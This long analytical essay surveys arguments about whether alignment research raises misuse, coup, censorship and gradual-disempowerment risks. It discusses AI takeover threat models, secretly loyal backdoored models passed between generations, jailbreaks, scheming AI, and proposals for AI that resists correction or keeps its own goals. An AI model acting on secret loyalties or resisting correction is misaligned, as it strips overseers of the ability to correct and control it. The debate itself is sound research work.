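Simon Friederich, also a philosopher, argued in 2023 that aligned AGI would also be a catastrophic danger. He defines aligned AGI as always trying to do what its operators want, whatever that is. They could use it as a weapon more versatile than any nuclear arsenal. They could set up a dictatorship whose surveillance no opposition could escape, and perhaps have the AGI extend the dictator's life, delaying any struggle over succession. A dictator might also give the AGI so much authority that it ended up in control. Friederich calls each of these scenarios extremely speculative, but he thinks some misuse on this scale is probable, and perhaps inevitable, in time.

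His reason is that misuse would threaten people for longer than misalignment. Misalignment is a danger while people are learning to build AGI, and that danger largely disappears if they learn to align it. Misuse remains a danger as long as aligned AGI exists, because good operators can become corrupt or be replaced by worse ones. If, for illustration, misalignment poses a one-time risk of 10% and catastrophic misuse has a 0.5% chance of happening in each later year, the cumulative risk from misuse passes 10% after 22 years and reaches 39% after a century.

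Those figures assume that the yearly chance never falls. If it halved every 20 years, the total would stay below 14% however long AGI existed. Friederich therefore needs a reason to think that institutions won't get better at preventing misuse, and he gives several. He doubts that rival AGIs would form a stable balance that kept their operators in check. Nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can tell when someone has used a nuclear weapon, whereas an attacker could use AGI secretly and deny it. If a country let only its elected leaders use AGI, an AGI aligned with a leader would resemble an army that obeyed the leader ahead of the law.

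Friederich suggests that democracies aim for AGI that is not aligned with any operator. It would respect human rights, resist anyone who tried to capture it, and have some preferences of its own. He compares it to a constitutional court, or to universities whose own norms help them withstand political pressure. This proposal is the weakest part of his case, because developers would have to give an AGI the right independent goals, and it might resist them if they got those goals wrong. One critic pointed out that people can know a system isn't fully aligned without knowing how far from aligned it is. Friederich recognises the danger of rushing to build such a system, and has since come to think that AGI development may have to slow down radically.

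### Why better alignment need not mean more misuse

Under Friederich's definition, misuse seems to follow logically from alignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree, because the risk of misuse depends heavily on whose goals the AGI shares. An AGI that shares only the goals of a company's executives may give no weight to anyone else's interests. But if it gives weight to every being whose interests matter morally, there are no outsiders it could harm for the group's benefit.

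Alignment also comes in degrees. An AGI might be aligned enough not to take over, but not enough for anyone to use it to carry out a long, complicated plan. Conversely, partial alignment might let someone use an AGI to commit a single catastrophic act while doing little to prevent a takeover.

An AGI is *statically* aligned with a group if its goals match the group's current goals, whether or not they will match later. It is *dynamically* aligned if its goals continue to match when the group changes its mind. Suppose a government trains an AGI to protect elections, and the president later decides to cancel the next one. A statically aligned AGI would go on protecting elections, while a dynamically aligned one would help cancel them. But if the government wanted to correct a mistake in the original training, only the dynamically aligned AGI would adopt the correction. Static alignment therefore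 carries more risk of takeover, and dynamic alignment more risk of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open which kind today's training produces. Models learn to follow changing instructions, which looks like dynamic alignment, but they also learn fixed preferences about how to behave.

Whether alignment research increases misuse is therefore an empirical question. Even if it does, the total risk can fall. Let *a* be the probability that the first AGI is aligned, *t* the risk of catastrophe if it isn't, and *m* the risk if it is:

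total risk = (1 − a) × t + a × m

Suppose an AGI that nobody controls has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe, and one that somebody controls has a 20% chance of being misused to cause one. Research that raises the chance of control from 50% to 70% then increases the chance of a misuse catastrophe from 10% to 14%, but reduces the total risk from 40% to 32%. If the 60% and 20% were swapped, the same research would raise the total from 40% to 48%. Whether the research reduces the total risk therefore depends on whether an AGI is more dangerous when nobody controls it than when somebody does. Research can also change these two risks themselves, so the details of each technique matter.

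### Three techniques and the people who could misuse them

Without any alignment, catastrophic misuse would be very hard, because nobody could get an AI to follow a plan reliably. Techniques that make AI predictable and useful also make it useful to malicious people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider two groups who might exploit this: users, who can only give instructions to a finished system, and designers, who can change the system itself. Anyone who steals a model's weights or downloads published weights is in much the same position as a designer.

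In *representation engineering*, researchers train a separate program to recognise the pattern in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, then strengthen that pattern while the model runs. They can use this method to make a model more or less honest, or more or less inclined to seek power. It requires access to the model's internals, so with a closed model the main danger comes from its designers.

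Learning from feedback includes RLHF and *constitutional AI*, in which a model judges answers in place of people. Companies use these methods to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Training for helpfulness and honesty also makes a model a better source of dangerous information. Training for harmlessness is meant to prevent this, but users keep finding ways round it. Designers can use the same methods to give a model new goals, and a small amount of further training can undo earlier safeguards. Anthropic's "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" (2022) acknowledges that the method would make harmful systems easier to train.

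Robustness research aims to keep a model's behaviour stable when the model receives unusual or hostile inputs. If it succeeded, it could stop users from tricking a model into ignoring its rules. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favour it because it doesn't directly change a model's goals, and they see no equally direct way for it to lead to a misuse catastrophe.

| Technique | Misuse by users | Misuse by designers |
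|---|---|---|
| Representation engineering | Little, unless they can reach the model's internals | More, by giving precise control over behaviour |
| Learning from feedback | More, if they can get round training for harmlessness | More, by making goals easy to replace |
| Robustness | Less, by blocking hostile inputs | No direct increase |

The last entry seems too favourable. Robustness protects whatever behaviour the designers chose, so a dictator would also want a system that nobody could trick into disobeying. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mention a similar problem for misalignment, since a perfectly robust system with badly chosen goals would be hard to redirect.

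They also suggest that making AI less able to act on its own involves a tradeoff. A passive system is less likely to take over, but it can't decide to resist someone who misuses it. An AGI that independently pursued the goal of resisting misuse might do so very effectively.

The main weakness of this assessment is that it compares aligned AI with a completely unaligned AGI, which would be hard to misuse. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to make their models follow instructions, so a safety researcher is really deciding whether to improve on what companies would do anyway. The extra misuse risk from that might be small. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't estimate it. They say the matter is necessarily speculative, that they have covered only a few techniques, and that alignment could be worthwhile even if it always increased misuse.

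### AI-enabled coups

In a 2025 report, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a more specific way that obedient AI could lead to catastrophe. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computer systems. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the people most likely to use it to stage a coup, even in established democracies.

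Every dictator so far has needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If armed forces replaced their soldiers with autonomous weapons that obeyed one person, there would be no soldiers to refuse that person's orders. A government could also use loyal AI to keep the economy running through a general strike.

A coup could also begin inside an AI company. After replacing most human researchers with AI, its chief executive could order the AI to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass this loyalty to its successor until such systems were running military equipment. The idea has some experimental support, since researchers have already built models with a programmed aim that stays hidden until a particular signal appears. Exclusive access to the best AI would make such a coup easier, because people outside the company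 might all lack the skill to detect the secret loyalty.

The scenario depends on one project getting well ahead of its rivals, or on armed forces adopting autonomous weapons before they can test them properly. It also depends on alignment working well enough to keep the AI loyal. A scheming AI might use the leader as cover and take power for itself.

Many of the defences against coups that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose would also help against an AI takeover. These include checking models for hidden loyalties, monitoring what AI systems do, being open about what those systems can do, and protecting them from tampering by insiders. A weakness is that the person planning a coup may be in charge of the defences. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar admit this, but argue that a leader could not remove all the defences alone, and might never consider a coup without seeing a clear opportunity.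 A more cynical commenter suggested that leaders who fear a coup might respond by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies, or by racing harder against other countries.

Davidson thinks human takeover is comparable in importance to AI takeover and much more neglected. He wrote that work on preventing it would be worthwhile even if it were only a tenth as bad. A reader replied that this figure could instead be a reason to favor a coup. If a coup ended the race to build AI and so prevented an AI takeover, it would replace a risk of losing everything with a certain loss of a tenth. Anyone who put the chance of AI takeover above 10% should then prefer the coup.

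The reply works only if a coup would remove much of the risk of AI takeover. Suppose the chance of takeover is 20% without a coup and *r* after one. The expected loss after a coup is r + 0.1 × (1 − r), which is below 20% only if *r* is below about 11%. Competition with other countries could easily keep *r* above that. A participant in the same discussion raised another objection. A human leader who seizes power with AI and keeps it has probably been using well-aligned AI, so an AI takeover was unlikely anyway. If the chance of takeover was only 5%, the coup would have made things worse even if it reduced that chance to zero. Davidson has also argued elsewhere that rule by one person might be worse than rule by AI.

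### Corrigibility and refusal

An obvious defence is to build AI that refuses to help with a coup. One reader of the report asked why companies should ever train "helpful-only" models, which lack the usual refusals and are used for internal work such as safety tests. Someone who replied agreed that a company could instead train such a model only when a particular test required it, then delete the weights.

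But a firm refusal can conflict with corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. Researchers who fear takeover value corrigibility because they expect developers to make mistakes. If an AI has learned the wrong goals, people can repair the damage as long as it accepts correction, but the mistake may be permanent if it resists. Another reader applied this to AI that acts on its own idea of what is good. That reader thought such an AI might have to take over to act on its values in a world where many people disagreed with them, and that people would have no way to recover if the values proved terrible.

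Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that if people can correct an AI's goals from outside, they can also replace good goals with bad ones. An AI that accepts instructions from whoever is in charge is only as safe as that person, and a coup can change who that is. For the same reason, they think researchers may need to reconsider an AI's tendency to preserve its own goals. Researchers usually treat this tendency as a warning sign of AI takeover, but it could also make the AI harder to misuse.

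Anna, who fears an AI takeover, and Carla, who fears misuse, could agree about how a corrigible AI would behave and still disagree about whether to build one. More experiments on corrigibility wouldn't help them much. They would learn more from evidence about how often training gives models goals nobody intended and how well companies control who can retrain them.

One compromise is an AI that may refuse to take part in something but never resists correction. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models takes roughly this approach. Under it, the models should not undermine legitimate human oversight, but they may decline tasks they consider wrong and must not help anyone seize power illegitimately. However, someone with the power to retrain the model could remove the refusal and then give the order again. Retraining takes longer and leaves more evidence than giving an order, so the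 compromise helps most where several people must approve any retraining.

Shutdown raises fewer problems than retraining, because someone who can switch an AI off gains much less than someone who can redirect it. A system that always allowed shutdown but accepted new goals only through a process no individual controlled would address much of Anna's concern and some of Carla's. Carla would still be exposed to a government that controlled the whole process.

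### Alignment methods as tools of censorship

Governments and companies already use alignment methods to control what people learn from AI, while coups and dictatorships run by AGI are still hypothetical. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argue that the methods serve whoever chooses the values. The training that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre.

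People disagree about where legitimate moderation ends, so Ball and Hackemann use a narrow definition of misuse. It covers uses that violate internationally recognised human rights, and uses that serve a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge what has happened.

Some researchers see opportunities for misuse at three stages. Developers can remove material from a model's initial training text, which is expensive but changes what the model knows. They can later train the model to refuse certain subjects or favour certain views, which costs less but is easier to undo. They can also add hidden instructions or filters to the finished product, which is cheap and quick but doesn't change what the model knows.

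Most of their evidence comes from China. The country's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions for testing whether a model's answers are "safe", and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must refuse. About half of the latter concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists from the *Financial Times* watched a Chinese model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. Ball and Hackemann's main example from a private company is Grok. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked, and Grok has promoted claims of a white genocide in South Africa, apparently because of a change to its hidden instructions.

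These cases show that people use alignment methods for censorship and political influence, but they are weaker evidence that alignment research has made either much easier. Lists of forbidden words are far older than language models, and changing a chatbot's hidden instructions requires almost no research. Ball and Hackemann also note that Western models avoid some subjects when people write to them in Simplified Chinese, but they attribute this to censored text in the training data, not to any decision by the developers, so the example has little to do with alignment methods. They acknowledge, too, that a government can simply ban foreign models. Their case is more persuasive about the future, since better alignment methods would let a censor suppress an idea however a user phrased the question.

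Ball and Hackemann describe a libertarian view on which jailbreaks are a safeguard for freedom, like the virtual private networks that people in repressive countries use to reach blocked websites. Robustness research that eliminated jailbreaks would stop citizens from getting round a censor as well as stopping terrorists from getting instructions for a weapon. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend this research because they are thinking mainly of terrorists.

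Ball and Hackemann nevertheless don't want alignment research to stop. They cite reports of people driven to suicide after using badly aligned chatbots, and argue that models without safeguards would help criminals and terrorists. They also expect the harm from misalignment to grow as AI acts with less supervision, and consider secure alignment critical if AGI arrives. They ask for independent audits, tests that can detect suppressed information without a developer's help, competition between models, better public understanding, and research papers that discuss misuse more honestly. Few of these measures would help people whose government controls both the developers and the auditors, but tests that outsiders can run might at least expose the censorship.

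### Governance and the idea of a misaligned coalition

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung put much of their hope in governance because it less often forces a choice between reducing the risk of takeover and reducing the risk of misuse. Both risks should fall if companies or countries slow their race, if models undergo independent risk assessments before release, if legal liability is clear, and if companies that sell computing power must know their customers. One exception is publishing a model's weights, which makes it harder to keep the model aligned and gives more people a chance to misuse it, but also lets independent researchers study safety and prevents a few companies from holding all the power.

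They think social conditions matter more for misuse than for a sudden takeover, since laws and institutions couldn't restrain an AI that could already overpower everyone. Governance is therefore a strong reply to concerns about misuse by users and companies, but a weaker one to Friederich, whose main fear includes the people who govern.

Ngo offers a different reply: stop dividing the danger into misuse and misalignment. He argues that the division made sense when AI was a tool. Once AI systems can act on their own for long periods, someone who wants to misuse one will simply tell it to do something harmful. From then on, it may behave just as it would if it had chosen the goal itself. The two cases differ only in how they begin, and he doubts that threats should be classified on that basis.

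Ngo uses his idea of a "misaligned coalition" of humans and AIs to focus on the size and position of the group seeking power. A misaligned AI on a server in the Bahamas is a very different threat from one that a company has deployed to a million people, or one that runs throughout a major army. People who fear small groups worry about AI spreading too widely, while those who fear governments and large companies worry about too few people controlling it. Ngo expects this disagreement to divide people along party lines in the United States, and he wants alignment researchers to find a way of thinking that covers both fears before the field splits.

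This works well for defences that detect or try to stop a seizure of power, because they don't depend on who started it. It works less well for deciding how AI should respond to its developers. Corrigibility makes a coalition led by a scheming AI less likely, but makes one led by a company's chief executive more likely. Calling both coalitions misaligned doesn't help a developer decide how obedient to make the system. The same is true of dynamic alignment and representation engineering, so the techniques that cause most of the disagreement still require the old distinction between AI-led and human-led takeovers.

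### Near misses and vast suffering

Alignment could also cause unintended harm through a near miss. Tomasik argues that an AI with no interest in anything like a person would have little reason to create minds that suffer. Alignment research might instead produce an AI that cares about minds but gets something important wrong.

A small accident at OpenAI shows how such an error could happen. In 2019 researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, on human preferences when a programming mistake reversed the sign of the reward. The model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text, the kind reviewers had rated lowest. The researchers were asleep while it trained and discovered the result afterwards. The model could produce what people disliked so reliably because the reward contained good information about their preferences.

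In an online discussion of whether safety research might make vast suffering more likely, a defender of the research compared it to improving one's aim at darts. The bullseye is a future that people would want. Some other areas of the board have terrible scores, and they represent futures in which an AI pursues something resembling what its programmers intended. A dart that misses the board scores zero, because an AI making paperclips probably creates no minds that can suffer, except perhaps its own. Better aim is dangerous for someone who would otherwise miss the board, but it helps someone who would hit it anyway.

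The comparison can be made more exact. Let *F* be the probability of an AI with goals far from human values and *N* the probability of a near miss. Suppose research turns a share *x* of the far misses into near misses, and a share *y* of the near misses into successes. Then:

change in the chance of a near miss = x × F − y × N

If both shares are 10%, *F* is 60% and *N* is 20%, research raises the chance of a near miss by 4 percentage points. If *F* is instead 10% and *N* is 60%, research lowers that chance by 5 points. People who agree on how much research improves aim can disagree about its effect on near misses because they expect different outcomes without it.

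The defender thought developers would hit the board by default, because they will want AI that understands human ideas such as suffering whether or not safety researchers help. Today's language models are some evidence for this. They learn a great deal about suffering from human writing before any alignment training begins, so withholding alignment research would not keep the concept out of them. But a near miss depends on the AI's goals, and an AI can know about suffering without having goals that involve it.

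One worry is that bringing an AI's goals closer to human values might increase suffering, even when they are already close. The AI might create many more minds, some of which might suffer. It might also come into conflict with other AIs, which could threaten to cause suffering to get their way. They would have no reason to make such threats to an AI that didn't care about suffering. This argument doesn't depend on a mistake in the AI's values, but it does assume that a future full of minds would contain enough suffering to outweigh the good in it, or that preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness.

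The defender's main reply was that AI safety includes deciding which kinds of AI not to build. Researchers might conclude that giving an AI a complete set of human values is too dangerous, and recommend systems that perform limited tasks or accept correction. Eliezer Yudkowsky has similarly argued that developers should keep an AI's design far from any design that could produce a fate worse than extinction, so that no single error can turn one into the other. An AI built only for a narrow task has no detailed account of human values for an error to reverse.

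The critic doubted that researchers could separate safe work from unsafe work. A study of how AI can learn human values might begin as theory and later help someone build the kind of system safety researchers had advised against. People who disagree about ethics may never agree on which designs to avoid, and publishing a finding makes it available to all of them. The critic could not tell whether most work on AI did more good than harm, and was looking for a mixture of projects whose risks might offset one another.

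The defender thought this was too pessimistic. A team that studies the rules of a new board game for an hour will probably beat one that throws them away, even though neither has played before. Some research, such as working out what would happen if an error reversed an AI's goals, also seems useful on almost any set of values. Both accepted that some projects are safe in this way and others are not, but the defender thought most technical safety research was harmless on any plausible view, while the critic thought nearly all of it involved a tradeoff. Neither checked this against a list of actual projects.

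The designs that avoid a near miss bring back the danger of misuse. A limited, correctable AI has no rich set of values to go wrong, so it has less basis for refusing an order to help with a coup. Developers could give it a few firm prohibitions, but these would have to cover orders nobody had foreseen. Someone who fears vast suffering may accept that weakness, while Carla would want the AI to understand human values well enough to recognise a tyrant.

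## The case that safe individual systems do not make a safe society

Some researchers think people could lose control of their future through the way many AI systems, companies and governments interact, even if every system does what its owner wants. Unlike a coup or an AI takeover, this catastrophe would have no human or machine culprit. Each company may have good reason to replace its staff with obedient AI, but if they all do it, most people lose their wages and their bargaining power. More obedient AI wouldn't prevent this and could bring it about sooner.

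### Critch's case for a social model

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argues that no technical advance in AI is safe in itself, because the effect of an advance depends on who learns about it and what they do with it. His examples are things that alignment researchers usually want. An obedient AI will help a programmer build a more dangerous one, and a truthful AI will answer the programmer's questions correctly. Tools for interpreting a model's internal computations help developers understand what they are building, and so build it faster.

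Like Nielsen, Critch thinks progress in alignment almost always brings powerful AI sooner, and he doesn't conclude that researchers should stop. He thinks an earlier arrival could sometimes be safer, because an AGI invented after people had built a huge surplus of computers might use them all at once and become powerful very suddenly.

Critch wants researchers to develop a *social model*, an explicit account of who will use their results and how, though he admits that he has no recipe for making one. The claim that people can misuse any advance is hard to deny, but it applies to every field, so it doesn't help a researcher choose between them. To guide that choice, Critch has to say what he expects society to do with each field's results.

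### Rating research by its likely uses

Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, scored ten fields on helpfulness, educational value and neglect. By "existential safety" he means preventing AI from posing risks at least as bad as human extinction. The helpfulness score measures whether the field's research will probably produce results that make such a catastrophe less likely, given that anyone can use them. Educational value is how much a researcher who cares about existential safety would learn from the field. Neglect is how far the field's technical progress falls short of what he thinks the world needs. He calls all the scores "entirely subjective".

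| Field | What researchers study | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | How to hold people and institutions responsible for what AI does | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Interpretability | How to make an AI's reasoning understandable | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Computational social choice | Algorithms for making group decisions | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Fairness | How to make an AI's decisions fair | 6 | 5 | 3 |
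| Human–robot interaction | How people and machines work together | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Side-effect minimisation | How to stop AI doing unintended harm during a task | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Agent foundations | Mathematical theories of how agents make decisions | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | How to train many AIs that interact | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Preference learning | How AI can learn what people want | 1 | 4 | 1 |
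| Robustness to new conditions | How to keep AI reliable when circumstances change | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Many alignment researchers would rank preference learning, which includes the work that led to RLHF, near the top. Critch gives it 1 out of 10 because he expects companies to use it mainly to design products and advertisements that people like. He similarly argues that success in alignment in general would let companies release powerful systems sooner, leaving governments less time to agree on treaties about their use. Companies will also pay for robustness research themselves because they need robust products. Multi-agent research would help them run fleets of interacting machines, and even its work on cooperation might teach machines to cooperate without people.

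These scores follow from a threat model. About half of Critch's motivation for writing was his worry that alignment research mostly considers one person and one AI, whereas he expects most of the danger to come from the complicated behaviour of many people and many AIs together. Scale alone makes disaster harder to avoid. If people carry out an AI operation a million times and the risks are independent, each operation must be about 99.99994% safe for even a 55% chance that none of them causes a disaster (0.9999994^1,000,000 ≈ 0.55).

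The high scores depend on what Critch calls *governance demands*, meaning public or political pressure for AI to have some effect or avoid one. Companies can dismiss a demand as impossible when the technique that would satisfy it is ten years away, but that excuse is much weaker once researchers have published the technique. When discussing accountability research, Critch compares AI companies with drug companies, which need permission to develop viruses and must submit to outside audits. In 2020, almost no such rules applied to an AI company that built something dangerous in private.

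Critch rates computational social choice highly because he expects an "alignment revolution". Once companies can align powerful AI with individual customers, commercial and political pressure will lead them to sell it widely. He thinks society will then change too fast for people to follow, and only algorithms will be able to hold other algorithms to account. Critch thinks it would be a terrible idea to let future AI decide what those algorithms should enforce, because people who had never worked on the question couldn't tell whether the AI's answers were reasonable.

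### Objections to the ratings

Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF, questioned Critch's assumption about when companies release products. If a company waits until a system reaches a fixed level of reliability, better research only brings the release forward. But a company may weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. In an invented example, a system scores 80 for reliability and 50 for speed, both scores rise by 2 points a month, and new research adds 4 points to reliability.

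| When the company releases the system | Without the research | With the research |
|---|---|---|
| When reliability reaches 90 | After 5 months, with reliability at 90 | After 3 months, with reliability at 90 |
| When reliability and speed add up to 150 | After 5 months, with reliability at 90 | After 4 months, with reliability at 92 |

Under the second rule, the research makes the released system more reliable and its release earlier. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in companies' real decisions that he treats it as the only factor. Evidence could settle this claim, and the many unreliable chatbots that companies have released since then count against it.

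Rohin Shah accepted Critch's aim of satisfying governance demands but thought it favoured the fields at the bottom of the table. A government might demand that chatbots never deceive people into thinking they are human. To comply, a company must train a model towards a behaviour that is hard to define, which is the subject of much preference learning. It must also make sure the behaviour persists in new situations, which requires robustness.

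Shah put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI that tries to do the wrong thing at about 10% if nobody made a special effort to reduce it, because companies already have strong reasons to prevent it. He suspected that Critch might agree, and that they differed mainly because Shah was more optimistic about how well governments and other institutions would cope. Critch later wrote that he considered problems other than misaligned individual systems the most likely source of an existential failure. Christiano also thought that most of the essay's unusual views came from unusual estimates of the size of the various risks.

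Other objections concern the link between research and regulation. One commenter, who had worked for a medical equipment company, pointed out that regulators already require such companies to document every step of development and can keep a product off the market. Regulators could require the same of AI companies without any new technique. Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, added that many demands for regulation are unjust or ineffective, such as demands for rules that protect established companies from new competitors. Critch thought even imperfect rules were valuable because they establish that the public has a say and because governments can improve them later.

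### How institutions could stop needing people

Critch explains why he distrusts a society of individually aligned AIs, but in his ratings he says little about how such a society would fail. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people influence them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions depend on human work and cooperation, so they do badly if they treat people too badly. The second influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

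In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People therefore do most of the producing and buying. If AI did the work more cheaply, companies would have less reason to pay people, and people would have less money to spend and so less influence over what companies make.

States depend on people for taxes, administration and defence. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits with a *rentier state*, one that gets most of its income from a resource such as oil. Such a government can ignore its citizens and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxing work, and its neglect of schools and hospitals makes workers 10% less productive. It loses 8% of its revenue. If taxes on work provide only 10% of its revenue, the same neglect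 costs it 1%, which may be less than it saves on schools and hospitals.

The comparison is suggestive, but oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. But every oil state has still needed human soldiers and officials, and a state run by AI might not need either.

Culture has had a similar limit, because an ideology that destroys its followers usually dies out with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology after its followers were ruined. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in Sydney, the hostile personality of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. News stories and posts about Sydney became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out the same personality in another company's model.

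Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions may not correct each other. If wages disappeared, the state could tax AI companies and support everyone, but people would then depend on the state just as it stopped depending on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion in favour of replacing more people. Those that refused to use AI would lose business to those that did, and countries would face the same pressure from their rivals. People could therefore lose most of their influence without anyone intending it. In the milder outcome they stay rich, but in the worse one AI businesses outbid them for land and energy, and they can no longer afford to live.

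### Research that makes AI a better substitute

If this account is right, alignment research can do harm by succeeding. Suppose an AI that handles insurance claims makes a $1,000 mistake in 2% of cases. A human reviewer who catches every mistake for $10 a case is worth paying, because the mistakes would otherwise cost an average of $20 a case. If researchers reduce the error rate to 0.5%, the mistakes cost only $5 a case, so the company dismisses the reviewer. Ben, who fears slop, would welcome the improvement, but someone who fears gradual disempowerment would worry that the company now depends on one fewer person.

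The same reliability can also help people keep their influence. Kulveit and colleagues want AI delegates that could represent people's interests in a world too fast for them to follow, and nobody should use an unreliable delegate, so they can't oppose all research that makes AI more capable or obedient. They leave open how to distinguish AI that adds to people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. Without an answer, researchers can use the threat model to clearly judge only a few techniques. Companies will also pay for many improvements in capability and obedience anyway.

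Most of their own proposals are of other kinds. They want researchers to measure the loss of human influence, for instance by tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI makes. They suggest laws that require human oversight or limit what AI may own, but expect these to work only for a time, because companies have more reason to evade a rule the more profit it costs them. In the long run they want a theory of "ecosystem alignment", which would explain how a whole society of people and AIs could keep serving human values. They say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

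### A model that contradicts its users

Even researchers who share this fear can disagree about how a model should behave. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It could keep people isolated in false beliefs they find agreeable, so Jha and colleagues suggest that reducing it might count as work against gradual disempowerment. Developers could give a model better access to established facts, so that it can more easily disagree with a user who is wrong. They could also train it to decline to help with pseudoscientific theories.

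But a model that overrules its users gives power to whoever decides when it should overrule them. Jha and colleagues point out that someone worried about gradual disempowerment could object to such a model too, because it might concentrate power in its developer. Better access to facts could also help a scheming AI, as could work to stop hallucination.

| Main fear | Effect that matters most | Verdict on the change |
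|---|---|---|
| People losing their independent judgement | The model challenges their mistakes | Good |
| AI companies gaining too much influence | The developer decides when to overrule people | Bad |
| Takeover by a scheming AI | The model may understand its own situation better | Bad without further safeguards |
| Misinformation and similar social harms | The model endorses fewer falsehoods | Good |

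The first two fears are both forms of gradual disempowerment. A researcher who prioritised the second might prefer a "non-judgmental" model that rarely contradicts anyone, but this would leave misguided users uncorrected. Jha and colleagues use the example to argue that researchers can't tell which behaviour to train from a broad aim such as preventing gradual disempowerment.

The conflict with takeover is weaker than it looks in the table. A sycophantic model can often give the right answer already, and the MASK test showed that a model's honesty can differ from the accuracy of its beliefs. Training a model to state what it already believes needn't teach it anything about its situation. The developer also gains almost no influence when its model corrects a user's arithmetic, though it could gain a great deal if the model argues with millions of people about politics. Researchers could therefore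 avoid much of the conflict by choosing a narrower method, but they would still have to decide what a model should do when the facts are in dispute.

### Whether aligned AI would be enough

Christiano's main reply to Critch was that people already know how to organize individuals into companies and governments, and that aligned AI could serve those institutions too. Aligned AIs could trade, vote or negotiate on people's behalf, and could explain society to them if it became too complicated to understand. Christiano agreed that institutions need to improve, but thought most of that work would not look like AI research, and that computer scientists might not be the best people to do it.

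Critch answered that giving everyone a more powerful assistant is like "turning up the volume" on what they already want, which could mean more conflict. He thinks an AI must also fit into society by being open about what it does and visibly fair to people other than its owner.

Critics of Kulveit and colleagues have developed Christiano's reply. One of the most detailed criticisms, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that aligned AI might govern better than selfish or incompetent people do, so refusing to give it control could be a grave mistake. It also argues that the scenario is convincing only if the AI is misaligned or a small group of people ends up with the power. On this view, people who own the AI companies will receive the profits even if they earn no wages, and they can have AIs invest for them as skilfully as any competitor does.

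The paper was defended against this criticism on several grounds. One was that at the time most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good the advice they received. A defender of the criticism replied that the same laws would exclude most AIs, and so would concentrate wealth among a few people instead of transferring it to machines. This is a strong reply if the question is whether humanity as a whole loses power, but it doesn't help the people who can't invest. Another answer was that investors are more exposed than workers. A worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension may have nothing.

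Kulveit also doubts that legal ownership guarantees control. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. Kulveit expects an AI that works for a government to serve the institution, not the people who nominally run it. If a citizen asked how to regain influence, the AI might explain that the necessary advice was illegal. One critic objected that the English kings' loss of power looks more like a series of takeovers than a quiet decline, since Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and drove out James II.

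An AI can also follow someone's wishes and still leave them worse off. Many people don't want anyone to question their religion or politics, and an AI that respects this won't warn them when those beliefs are leading to disaster. Developers could instead build an AI that makes people wiser, but it would have to contradict its users, and people would again disagree about who decides when it should.

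Some critics asked for a concrete story in which power passes to AI and not to shareholders or dictators. One wondered why no politician would win votes by pointing out that people were starving while AI companies prospered. A co-author replied that AI rights would probably be the most important change, and the first. If AIs could own property, profits would no longer have to go to any person. Another co-author suggested that leaders might knowingly accept a bargain in which they stayed rich and powerful for a century and their AI then took over. These answers fill some of the gaps but don't give the complete story the critics wanted.

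### Whether takeover would come first

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that other dangers are more urgent. By the time an AI takeover or a coup is obvious, it may be too late to stop it, and powerful opponents will resist any attempt. If people lost influence gradually, they would have time to understand the problem and AI to help them solve it, so most of the work can wait.

This argument assumes that people will still be able to act when they notice the problem. Kulveit and colleagues expect gradual disempowerment to weaken the institutions that would correct it. One of them also thinks it makes a takeover more likely, as a race between companies does. If so, work on gradual disempowerment shouldn't wait until the danger of takeover has passed. Opinions about the probabilities also differ widely. One commenter put the chance of gradual disempowerment or an extreme concentration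 of power at about 40%, and the chance of a direct takeover by a scheming AI at about 10% after safety measures.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises a different assumption, that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose power. It argues that this assumption underlies both the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues and one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until some event makes it collapse. AI depends on chip factories, electricity and investors, which a troubled society might fail to provide. The scenario of Kulveit and colleagues doesn't require a sudden leap in AI, but it does require progress to continue until AI can replace most human work.

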